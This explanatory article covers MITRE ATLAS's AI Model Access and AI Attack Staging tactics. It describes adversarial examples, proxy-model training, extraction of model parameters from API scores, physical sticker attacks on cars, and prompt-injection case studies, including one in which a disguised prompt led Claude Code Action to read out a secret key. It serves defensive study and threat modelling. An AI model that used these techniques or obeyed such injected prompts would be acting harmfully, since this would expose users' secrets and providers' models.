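# AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging: the two tactics MITRE ATLAS adds to ATT&amp;CK

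## What are the two tactics that ATLAS adds?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target artificial intelligence systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, based its layout on ATT&CK, its older and larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each catalogue is a table that MITRE calls a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning something an attacker wants at one point in an attack, and the entries in the column are ways of getting it. In the July 2026 release of the data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the matrix has sixteen columns, and fourteen of them refer to a column of ATT&CK. The two that don't are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker gains the ability to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers how an attacker prepares an attack on it.

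### Models, queries and gradients

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input (an image, a file, a sentence) and θ stands for all the parameters together. Training sets the parameters. The developer runs examples with known answers through the model, uses a loss function L to measure how wrong each output is, and shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient ∂L/∂θ, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. After many rounds, the developer fixes θ and deploys the model. A user can then send it an input and receive an output. Each such exchange is a query, and programs make queries through an interface called an inference API.

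An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input, holding θ fixed and computing the gradient ∂L/∂x to find which small changes to x would change the output most. An adversarial example, which ATLAS calls "adversarial data", is an input altered to make the model give the output the attacker wants. In images, the alteration is usually too slight for a person to mind or even notice.

A simple example shows how a slight change can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, then decides by whether the sum is above or below zero. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the sum by only 0.0001. But changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that pushes the sum toward the other side of zero, moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which flips the decision if the sum was less than 1 away from zero. Real networks are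 nonlinear, but they behave roughly linearly over small enough changes.

To compute ∂L/∂x exactly, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker with black-box access can send queries and read the answers but cannot see the parameters. This attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel slightly at a time, querying again, and recording how the score changes. In the toy case, a single estimate takes about 10,000 queries. The attacker can also build or obtain a similar model, called a proxy, and compute gradients on that. MITRE describes black-box optimization as generally less effective than white-box optimization and says it requires more queries but much less access.

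### Tactics, techniques and the kill chain

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to document what well-resourced intruders did on companies' Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* for ATT&CK describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". An intruder who wants passwords is pursuing the tactic of credential access. Dumping stored credentials from a machine is a technique for it, and dumping them from LSA Secrets, a Windows credential store, is a sub-technique. A procedure is what a particular intruder did with a particular tool.

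ATLAS keeps ATT&CK's structure of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. It also contains case studies, each of which describes one incident or security exercise step by step and lists a tactic and a technique for every step. Since September 2025, ATLAS data have also included a maturity label for techniques, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the strength of the evidence. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

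With Reconnaissance at the left edge of the matrix and Impact at the right, the columns look like a timeline. The idea of an attack as a timeline has its own history. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and applied it to the intrusions they were seeing at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Their chain has seven phases:

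1. Reconnaissance: the intruder picks a target and gathers, say, staff email addresses.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote-control program and an exploit into a deliverable such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file goes out by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the remote-control program settles in.
6. Command and control: the program calls out to a server and gives the intruder hands-on access.
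7. Actions on objectives: the intruder takes or damages what they came for.

Each phase of the chain depends on the ones before it, so in the paper's phrase "just one mitigation breaks the chain". A defender who catches an intruder at phase five can assume that phases one to four succeeded and search for their traces. Anything the attacker reuses, in any phase, is also a weakness. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a new exploit in the process. In March, the group returned with the same exploit, repackaged and delivered over new infrastructure. It got past the defences that had worked in December, but a mitigation elsewhere in the chain still stopped the attempt.

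MITRE calls ATT&CK's tactics unordered. It says that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an intruder's goals change along the way, and contrasts this with the ordered phases of the Lockheed Martin model. It is less clear whether ATLAS's tactics are ordered. MITRE's own text for Reconnaissance and Resource Development speaks of "phases of the adversary lifecycle". An older copy of the data at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stores each technique's tactic under the key "kill_chain". *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, presents the matrix as an attack lifecycle running from left to right. The format does not require attacks to follow that order, and at least one recent case study has Discovery, a column well to the right, before Resource Development.

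### The definitions and the ten techniques

MITRE defines AI Model Access as a tactic in which "the adversary is attempting to gain some level of access to an AI model." Access can range from full knowledge of the model's internals to being physically present where its data originate. An attacker may have to get into the system that houses the model, or may reach it through a public API or a product that uses it.

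In AI Attack Staging, the attacker is "leveraging their knowledge of and access to the target system to tailor the attack". MITRE's examples are training proxy models, poisoning the target model and crafting adversarial data. MITRE adds that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes those steps hard to mitigate.

| Tactic | Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
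| AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access | Queries the model through an interface open to them | Realized |
| AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service | Uses a product that has the model inside it | Realized |
| AI Model Access | Physical Environment Access | Changes what is in front of the sensors that feed the model | Demonstrated |
| AI Model Access | Full AI Model Access | Obtains the architecture, the parameters and the list of output classes | Demonstrated |
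| AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model | Trains, replicates or downloads a stand-in for the target | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Manipulate AI Model | Alters a model's weights, architecture or bundled files | Realized |
| AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data | Modifies an input so that the target gives the output they want | Realized |
| AI Attack Staging | Verify Attack | Tries the attack out on the API or on an offline copy | Demonstrated |
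| AI Attack Staging | Generate Deepfakes | Produces synthetic media that pass for authentic | Realized |
| AI Attack Staging | Generate Malicious Commands | Has a language model write the commands for an attack | Realized |

PromptRiskDB, a third-party index of the ATLAS data, has the same totals, with four techniques under Model Access and six on its page for *AI Attack Staging*. None of the ten has a reference to an ATT&CK technique. Eight date from May 2021. The other two, for deepfakes and malicious commands, date from October and November 2025. They fit the definition of staging loosely, because MITRE describes it as preparation for an attack on a target AI model, and a cloned voice on the telephone or a script from a chatbot may not target a model.

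Model Access is the fourth column, between Initial Access and Execution. Attack Staging is the thirteenth, between Collection and Command and Control. It was twelfth until MITRE added Lateral Movement in late 2025, and AI Posture Check's *MITRE ATLAS for AI Defenders* still reproduces the older list of fourteen columns. The late position fits an attacker who breaks in, collects data or model files, and builds the attack from them. MITRE's entry for collecting AI artifacts lists staging as one of the purposes. The position fits less well when an attacker trains a proxy on public data before touching the victim.

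That older list also has the older names. Until recently the two tactics were called ML Model Access and ML Attack Staging, and earlier data in the threat-sharing project MISP has matching technique names, such as "ML Model Inference API Access". MITRE probably changed the names in April 2025. Eleven of the sixteen tactics, including Attack Staging, have a last-modified date of 9 April 2025, and MITRE's list of updates includes a release that month. However, the dates don't show what changed, and another edit that October overwrote the earlier date for Model Access. The entry for Persistence still has the older wording "modified ML artifacts".

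The fourteen tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK no longer match exactly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in April 2026. ATLAS still lists Defense Evasion as a single tactic and links it to the ATT&CK identifier TA0005, which now belongs to Stealth, as the security firm PT Security reported.

### Why ATT&CK had no place for them

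The better argument for a separate Model Access column is that an attacker can harm a model by using it as its owner permits. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion by a payload that breaches a trusted boundary, a presence inside that boundary, and actions that start from that presence. ATT&CK's Initial Access similarly covers the first foothold in the victim's systems. But someone can buy an ordinary account with an image-recognition service and send it a hundred thousand pictures, each the kind of query the service is meant to answer. Without a payload or a foothold, that customer may obtain a working copy of the model (model extraction) or a picture that the model will misclassify every time (evasion).

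MITRE says attackers can use inference API access to learn about the model, to build and test an attack, and to deliver the input that does the damage. ATT&CK's Reconnaissance tactic already covers permitted information gathering, such as reading a company's public web pages. But a web page plays no further part in the attack once the intruder has read it, whereas the API may be in use from beginning to end.

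The argument covers three of the four access techniques but only part of the fourth, Full AI Model Access. An attacker can download the parameters if the developer has published them, but if they are secret, the attacker has to steal them through an ordinary intrusion. Credentials also blur the line between the two tactics. MITRE lists Valid Accounts as a means of Initial Access and includes the abuse of other people's API keys in it. A thief with a stolen key and a customer with a paid one can therefore send identical queries, though only the thief has performed Initial Access. The tactics still differ because access to a system is separate from access to the model it runs. An intruder on a company's mail server has a foothold in the system but no access to a model, while a paying customer can query the model without a foothold.

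Attackers can do much of the work in AI Attack Staging by computation, away from the victim. This is the usual argument for the tactic, but it does not set staging apart, because malware authors also work on their own machines. Weaponization in the kill chain also happens away from the victim, and the defences that Hutchins and colleagues list against it are network monitoring systems, which can catch a weapon only once it is on its way. ATT&CK also has a technique for making tools before an operation, Develop Capabilities, under Resource Development. Some staging is visible to the victim. An attacker who queries the target to optimize an input or check the finished attack uses an interface that the victim may be monitoring.

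The remaining difference is dependence on the target. An exploit works on every machine with the same flaw in the same software, while an adversarial example depends on what one model has learned. To craft such an example, the attacker uses either access to that model or a proxy that resembles it closely enough. The difference is one of degree, since some adversarial examples work on several models and some malware is made for a single victim. But it explains why MITRE defines staging in terms of knowledge and access, and why ATLAS also adds a tactic for gaining access to models.

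ATT&CK also lacks these two tactics because MITRE builds it mainly from public incident reports about company networks, cloud services and phones. Attacks on models appeared in the research literature long before they appeared in incident reports, so MITRE had little to record. *MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, describes ATT&CK's design partly as a guide for people who want to build similar catalogues for other technologies, and ATLAS is one of these catalogues. ATT&CK has since begun to cover AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, dated 13 October 2026, announces AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and places them within fifteen Enterprise tactics, which include neither of the two that ATLAS adds.

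### The border with Resource Development

Attack Staging is hardest to separate from a sub-technique elsewhere in ATLAS called Adversarial AI Attacks. MITRE puts this sub-technique under Develop Capabilities, which is part of Resource Development in both ATLAS and ATT&CK. It covers attackers who start from existing software libraries, implement ideas from research papers, or "develop custom made attacks for the victim model". The definition of Attack Staging also describes tailoring an attack to the target model.

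A workable rule would separate an attack program from its output. Writing code that searches for adversarial images would be Develop Capabilities, and running it against a particular model to get a particular image would be Craft Adversarial Data. Some other entries fit this rule. MITRE lists stickers and T-shirts with adversarial patterns under the acquisition of infrastructure, so the printed shirt counts as a resource, while computing its pattern counts as staging. But MITRE doesn't state the rule, and the phrase about custom attacks doesn't fit it, so two careful analysts could tag the same work differently.

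Stage Capabilities is confused with AI Attack Staging mostly because of its name. It means putting finished tools where they will be needed, such as on a rented server, on GitHub, or in a model registry like Hugging Face. In one case study, researchers used a malicious email or document to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory and extract a user's private data. MITRE tagged an earlier step, setting up a server to receive the data, as Stage Capabilities. That step involved no work on a model. If an attacker tampers with a model's weights and then uploads the file for others to download, the tampering is AI Attack Staging and the upload is Stage Capabilities.

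In another case study, researchers studied Claude Code Action, an Anthropic coding agent that responds to activity on GitHub. They worked out which of its tools ran outside the protective sandbox, then wrote a prompt, disguised as a compliance task, that told the agent to read out a secret key. MITRE describes the prompt as "tailored" to the agent. Using knowledge of the target to write an input that makes it misbehave closely fits the definition of AI Attack Staging, but MITRE tagged the step as Resource Development. One partial explanation is that Craft Adversarial Data applies only to what MITRE calls predictive AI, such as classifiers and detectors, and a language model is generative. If that is the reason, the same kind of preparation falls under different tactics depending on the type of model, and anyone who counts Attack Staging steps across the case studies will miss attacks prepared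 by writing a prompt.

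## What does each kind of model access let an attacker do?

The four techniques under AI Model Access differ in what the attacker can send to the model and what the model returns. These differences determine which attacks can follow. MITRE has a single entry for the inference API, but the table splits it into two rows because an API that returns only an answer supports fewer attacks than one that also returns scores.

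| Access | What the attacker can send | What comes back | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference API, answers only | Any input the API accepts, in large numbers | A label or a text | Listing the output classes, copying the model from its answers, testing an attack, evasion |
| Inference API, with scores | The same | The answer and the probabilities of some or all outputs | The same with fewer queries, plus reconstruction of training data, membership inference from scores, and recovery of some parameters |
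| AI-Enabled Product or Service | Whatever the product passes to its model, such as a photo or an email | The product's reaction, sometimes with details in logs or metadata | Evasion by trial and error, learning about the model indirectly |
| Physical Environment Access | Objects and patterns that a sensor picks up | Often nothing, at most a visible effect | Evasion |
| Full AI Model Access | Any input, on the attacker's own hardware | Every score, every parameter and exact gradients | White-box optimization, testing out of the victim's sight, free use of the model |

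Suppose one image classifier returns only "cat" and another returns cat 0.91, dog 0.06, fox 0.03. An attacker who wants the picture classified as a dog changes a few pixels and queries again. With scores, a fall in the cat score from 0.91 to 0.90 shows that the change helped. With labels alone, the answer may stay "cat" through hundreds of small changes, and the attacker learns little until it changes. Scores can also reveal information about the training data, since models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. As MITRE describes it, model inversion (reconstructing training data from outputs) relies on confidence scores. Its entry for membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data) lists statistics of scores as one method. MITRE's mitigations reflect the difference between scores and labels by suggesting showing fewer results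 and rounding the numbers, but its list of access techniques does not separate the two.

An API also helps attackers prepare attacks on other companies' products. Many applications run on the same few large models, so an attacker can look for a weakness in one of these models through its developer's API and then use it against applications built on that model.

An AI-enabled product may return much less information than an API. A phone's face unlock sends its model a picture from the phone's own camera and shows the user only whether the phone unlocked. Products can also reveal more than their makers intended. If a spam filter writes its score into the header of each message, anyone with a mailbox behind that filter can read roughly what a scoring API would return.

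With Physical Environment Access, the attacker can change the scene but can't set pixel values directly. Distance, angle, light and the camera all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the model, which is why MITRE refers to "modified versions" of digital attacks. The attacker often can't see the model's output either. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't see how passing cars classify it unless they own one of those cars, in which case they also have product access.

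An attacker with Full AI Model Access can run the model on their own hardware and query it as often as they like without the victim seeing any of this activity.

### Route and knowledge

The API, product and physical entries in the list describe how an attacker reaches a model, while Full AI Model Access describes how much the attacker knows about it, which can come from sources such as a public download or a theft. One attacker can therefore fit two entries at once. If a company builds a customer-service chatbot on a model with public parameters, an attacker can download the model and know everything about it, but can reach the deployed copy only by typing into the chat window.

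A single ATLAS technique can also cover different levels of access. Researchers often call access between white-box and black-box "grey-box". *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) uses the term for access to a model's output scores and says that many APIs for leading models expose the top 20. In ATLAS, a customer who sees 20 scores and one who sees none both have AI Model Inference API Access.

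Some kinds of access don't fit well anywhere in the list. For example, a fine-tuning API lets a customer upload training examples and query the resulting model, so the customer changes the parameters without seeing them. MITRE's API entry covers only inference. Two of MITRE's attack techniques, Training Data Poisoning and Poison AI Model, mention fine-tuning, but they describe an attack that uses this access, not the access itself.

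Write access to training data fits the four entries even less well. An attacker who can alter the data can plant a backdoor in a model they have never queried. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. According to MITRE's entry for Training Data Poisoning, attackers may reach the data through the training pipeline or the supply chain. Altering the data is a way of influencing a model, but Model Access as defined is mostly about using a finished model or looking inside one.

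Then there is the hardware. A side channel is a trace that a computation leaves behind, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory access. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, grade attackers by the access they hold:

- Remote software access: the attacker can use the system over a network, for example through an API.
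- Privileged software access: the attacker controls the operating system or the software that runs virtual machines.
- Digital hardware access: the attacker can read hardware measurements, for example by renting space on the same cloud machine, and may infer weights and layer structure from them.
- Physical hardware access: the attacker has the device in hand and can copy its memory or use its debugging ports.

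ATLAS's physical entry is about what a sensor captures, so it doesn't cover the last of these. An attacker who copies a whole model out of a device's memory has Full AI Model Access. An attacker who learns only the sizes of the model's layers has more than an API customer but much less than full access, and ATLAS has no entry for that level of access. The grades of Banerjee and colleagues, in turn, don't include an attacker who only changes what a camera captures.

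### How output scores reveal part of the model

An attacker who has only API access can also recover some of a model's parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using models that OpenAI was selling at the time, after getting the company's permission.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt p, every layer except the last helps to reduce it to a list of h numbers, the hidden state g(p). The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, per token:

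z = W·g(p)

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The number of tokens, l, is much larger than the hidden dimension, h. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

In a toy model with h = 2 and three tokens, the last layer scores the first token with the first hidden number, the second token with the second, and the third token with their sum. The hidden state (2, 5) then produces the scores (2, 5, 7), and (1, 3) produces (1, 3, 4). An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. All the outputs lie on a two-dimensional plane in three-dimensional space, so the hidden state must have at least two numbers that affect the scores.

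For a real model, the attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than h, and makes the answers the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden state, so Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, its number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed h. The first h answers will almost always be independent, and each later answer is then a linear combination of them.

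Rounding errors make it hard to count the dimensions directly, so Carlini and colleagues compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the outputs extend in each independent direction, and look for the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047. They did about as well on four of the other five open models they tried. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. They found only 757, and traced the difference to the model effectively using only that many.

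The same calculation also gives the attacker the last layer, W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. Singular value decomposition writes Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ, and the columns of U·Σ with non-negligible singular values form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. More queries can't remove the mixing completely, because different combinations of last layer and hidden states can produce exactly the same outputs.

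No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the raw scores. OpenAI's gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. A large enough bias B lifts any token i into the top five. Let R be the token that was already the likeliest, and let y stand for the log-probabilities that come back. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both scores, so it cancels:

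y_i − y_R − B = z_i − z_R

One query gives four such differences, and the attacker can get the rest by applying the bias to other tokens in the vocabulary. To find only h, the attacker needs the scores of slightly more than h tokens.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
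| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

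Hiding the scores would not have stopped the attack, because Carlini and colleagues also designed versions for an API that returns only the chosen token. The attacker raises the bias on one token until it becomes the output, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's score and the top token's. Their best version still relies on the bias setting and takes 3.7 queries per score, about fifteen times the 0.25 needed when the API returns the top five log-probabilities. Whether an attacker can recover scores therefore depends on what customers can send to the API as well as on what it returns.

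The attackers learned the model's hidden dimension, which is a clue to its total size, and recovered its last layer, which is part of the model itself. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the next one, because the earlier layers are nonlinear and the same simple algebra doesn't work on them. An attacker with this layer has some white-box knowledge but still can't compute a gradient through the whole model.

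Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. With under $1,000 in queries, they estimated from a drop in singular values that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden dimension of about 4,096. OpenAI has not published a confirmation. The API gave slightly different answers to identical queries, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. These inconsistencies raised the estimated cost of mapping the full output space from $512 to $2,724.

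Finlayson and colleagues instead use the result to identify models. The space in which a model's outputs lie serves as a signature, so an outsider can check whether an API is still serving the same model. The researchers suggest that providers might keep the leak as a feature, because customers could use it to catch a provider that swaps models without notice. An attacker could use the same signature to find out which model is behind a service, which ATLAS files under Discovery.

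Some later work is theoretical. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies when queries are enough to copy hidden Markov models, a much older and simpler kind of language model, and a wider class that includes them. Fedzechkina and colleagues looked for information about the input instead of the parameters. They showed pictures to three open models and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers to guess facts about the picture from the scores for the model's one-word reply. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affect the answer, such as noise in the image. With more scores, the classifiers could reliably tell the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. This leak matters when one person supplies the picture and another can see the scores.

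Even text-only access can reveal more than the visible reply. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning that their providers hide from users. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering such reasoning from real sessions that people had published online. In one example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the recovered text included an API key that the user had pasted into the conversation, next to a note not to repeat the key in the reply. The privacy examples are individual cases, so they don't show how often recovered reasoning exposes private information.

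### Stickers on road signs

An attacker with API access can learn about a model by querying it, but one who can only show it a printed sticker usually needs that knowledge beforehand. In the early road-sign experiments, researchers computed a pattern using an object detector they could inspect, printed it, stuck it on a sign and filmed the result. In the original papers, RP2 (2018) hid signs from detectors in 63.5% of cases, SIB (2019) in 60.5% and FTE (2022) in 98.8%. On other research models, the rates fell to 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

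Tests on commercial cars were rare. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system on the road, and the FTE researchers also succeeded against one unnamed vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), using four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because none of the original teams had released code. They computed each attack on two public detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, so there were five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

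Wang and colleagues tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. The attack failed on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on every run in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against stop signs on the car that recognized both types. One of them used RP2, which transferred worst between models, while FTE, which transferred best, failed on all four cars.

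Wang and colleagues suggest one reason is memory. They showed three of the cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The cars still reacted to the missing sign. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work every time the car might otherwise detect the sign, while one meant to make the car see a fake sign has to work only once. If a car had ten independent chances to detect a sign, a sticker that fooled it 90% of the time on each chance would hide the sign in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of drives. A fake sign that fooled it 10% of the time on each chance would register in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some that had succeeded about 50% to 90% of the time dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

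Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The car without it resisted every attack, and two attacks fooled a car that had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably matter too, since the attackers had no access to the cars' models. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, though they tested only four of the brands, and assumes that each brand's cars behave alike.

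The average of 6.67% also understates the risk from an attacker who can rent the car. Two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time on the vulnerable model, and the attacker can find out which with a few drives in a car park. Product access therefore lets the attacker choose an effective sticker before using physical access to carry out the attack.

### A stage or a condition?

Attackers keep using model access after they gain it, although MITRE gives the tactic a single column, as if it were one step. MITRE partly acknowledges this in its definition of the tactic, where it writes that attackers may use "varying levels of model access during the course of their attack", from preparing it to doing the damage.

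The techniques differ greatly in when the attacker has access and for how long. Carlini and colleagues needed access throughout their attack, for up to millions of queries, and a change to the API could have stopped them halfway. An attacker who steals a model's parameters gains access once and keeps it, because the victim can't recall a copy. With the road signs, the attacker staged the attack by computing the pattern before having any access to the target, and gained access only by putting up the sign, almost at the moment of harm.

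Access can be defended as a stage because ATT&CK does something similar. An intruder's foothold lasts beyond Initial Access, but that column covers only the moment of entry. Recording that moment is useful because opening an account or downloading a model file can leave a log entry. The comparison fits stolen parameters well and a new API account reasonably well. It fits the sticker poorly, because the attacker gains access and attacks at the same moment.

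Banerjee and colleagues instead use ATT&CK's tactics as the columns of their chart and the attacker's level of access as the rows, so an attack has a level of access at every step. This suits models better than a single column does, but a fixed row can't show access that grows during an attack. In an example they describe but do not test, a remote user who starts with permission to send text ends up altering the model's parameters. The user's prompt triggers a software bug that makes the machine read the same memory repeatedly, which flips bits in the model's stored weights.

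ATLAS could record such changes in its current format. Its case studies can already use a tactic more than once, as the one on Claude Code Action does with Execution, so an analyst could list Model Access again whenever the attacker's access changes. The four techniques would still be too broad to capture the change in Carlini and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker started with an API account and then also obtained one layer of the model.

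## How does a proxy model replace access to the real one?

An attacker with black-box access can't compute the target's gradients exactly, but can compute a proxy model's and hope they point in roughly the same direction. According to MITRE, proxies "simulate complete access to the target model in a fully offline manner". Attackers can indeed work offline, running their own proxy as often as they like where the victim can't see. But "complete access" is an overstatement, because a proxy gives exact gradients for a different model. An attack computed on the proxy helps only if it transfers, meaning it also works on the target.

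### Three sources of a proxy

MITRE lists three ways to get a proxy. One is to build it from gathered material, such as data and architectures that resemble the victim's. Suppose a hospital's researchers publish a paper that names the network design and the public X-ray collection used for their diagnostic model. An attacker can download the X-rays and train the same design on them. MITRE notes that organizations often train open architectures on private data, so even the name of the architecture helps. Attackers can also train a proxy by replication, using the target's answers as labels, or download a pre-trained model and use it as it is.

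| Source of the proxy | What the attacker needs | What the victim could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered data and architectures | Representative data, some knowledge of the task, computing power for training | Downloads, if the victim hosts the files |
| The target's answers | Query access, a few starting inputs, computing power for training | Every query |
| A pre-trained model | A public model that handles similar inputs | Nothing until the finished attack arrives |

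The three ways of creating a proxy model overlap. MITRE counts pre-trained models among the artifacts an attacker can gather to train a proxy, so an attacker who downloads a public model and trains it further on public data fits two of the entries. An attacker who trains it on the target's answers arguably fits all three.

Victims who host their own data or model files may learn who downloaded them, and some ask for a name, an email address or a written request first. Replication leaves the most evidence, because the attacker has to query the victim's model for every training label. However, D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, doesn't yet connect *Train Proxy via Replication* with any defence.

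### Training on the target's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed how to build a proxy for an image classifier with few queries. Their attacker sees only the target's top label, without scores, and has no large training set. Querying every possible input is out of the question, since a picture of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms. The attacker therefore has to choose informative inputs, which the algorithm does in a loop:

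1. Collect a few seed inputs. For a model that reads handwritten digits, these might be ten images of each digit, 100 in all.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the proxy on the labelled inputs.
5. Make a new input from each old one, using the proxy's gradients.
6. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3. After several rounds, stop and craft adversarial examples on the proxy.

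Step 5 uses the proxy's Jacobian J, a table of how quickly each output score changes with each pixel. The attacker takes the row for the label that the target gave the image and moves every pixel by a fixed step λ:

x′ = x + λ · sign(J[label])

Suppose the target has labelled an image as a 3. If the proxy's score for "3" rises as a certain pixel gets brighter, the attacker brightens that pixel by λ. If the score falls, the attacker darkens it by λ. Papernot and colleagues used a λ of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The proxy's score changes quickly in this direction, so the target's label for the new image helps check whether the proxy has learned the right boundary. When the researchers chose new inputs with random noise instead, the proxies failed to learn.

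The set doubles with each round, so 100 seeds become 800 inputs after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the attacker can extend only a random sample in later rounds. With 400 new inputs in each of the last three rounds, six rounds take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on three commercial services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, that trained models automatically on customers' data. They uploaded MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and attacked the resulting models through the services' interfaces. MetaMind's model, which was 94.97% accurate on ordinary digits, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with a proxy whose training started from 150 MNIST images. When the proxy's training started instead from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%. For Amazon and Google,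 they started with 100 MNIST images and trained two proxies for each service, a neural network and a much simpler logistic regression model.

| Queries | Amazon, neural proxy | Amazon, logistic proxy | Google, neural proxy | Google, logistic proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

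The 2,000-query runs also used a second refinement, which periodically reversed the direction of the step in the formula above.

The proxies did not have to be good classifiers. The one that began with trackpad digits read only 67% of MNIST's test digits correctly. In another test, on German traffic signs, a proxy with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred about as well as those from proxies with 71%. A thief who wants to replace a paid service needs a copy that gives the right answers, whereas this attacker needs one whose answers change in similar directions. (Attackers who try to infer who was in the training data also train stand-ins, known as shadow models, but for a different purpose.)

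The researchers measured these success rates under easy conditions. They knew the task, counted any wrong digit as a success, and allowed each pixel to change by 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. In a separate experiment on a model of their own, the rate rose from 22% to 85% when they raised the allowed change from 0.25 to 0.5. The proxy's architecture also mattered, although the researchers call its effect limited. With changes of 0.4, the rate on their own model ranged from 43% to 76% across nine proxy designs, and the proxy that copied the target's design did best.

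### Aligned gradients

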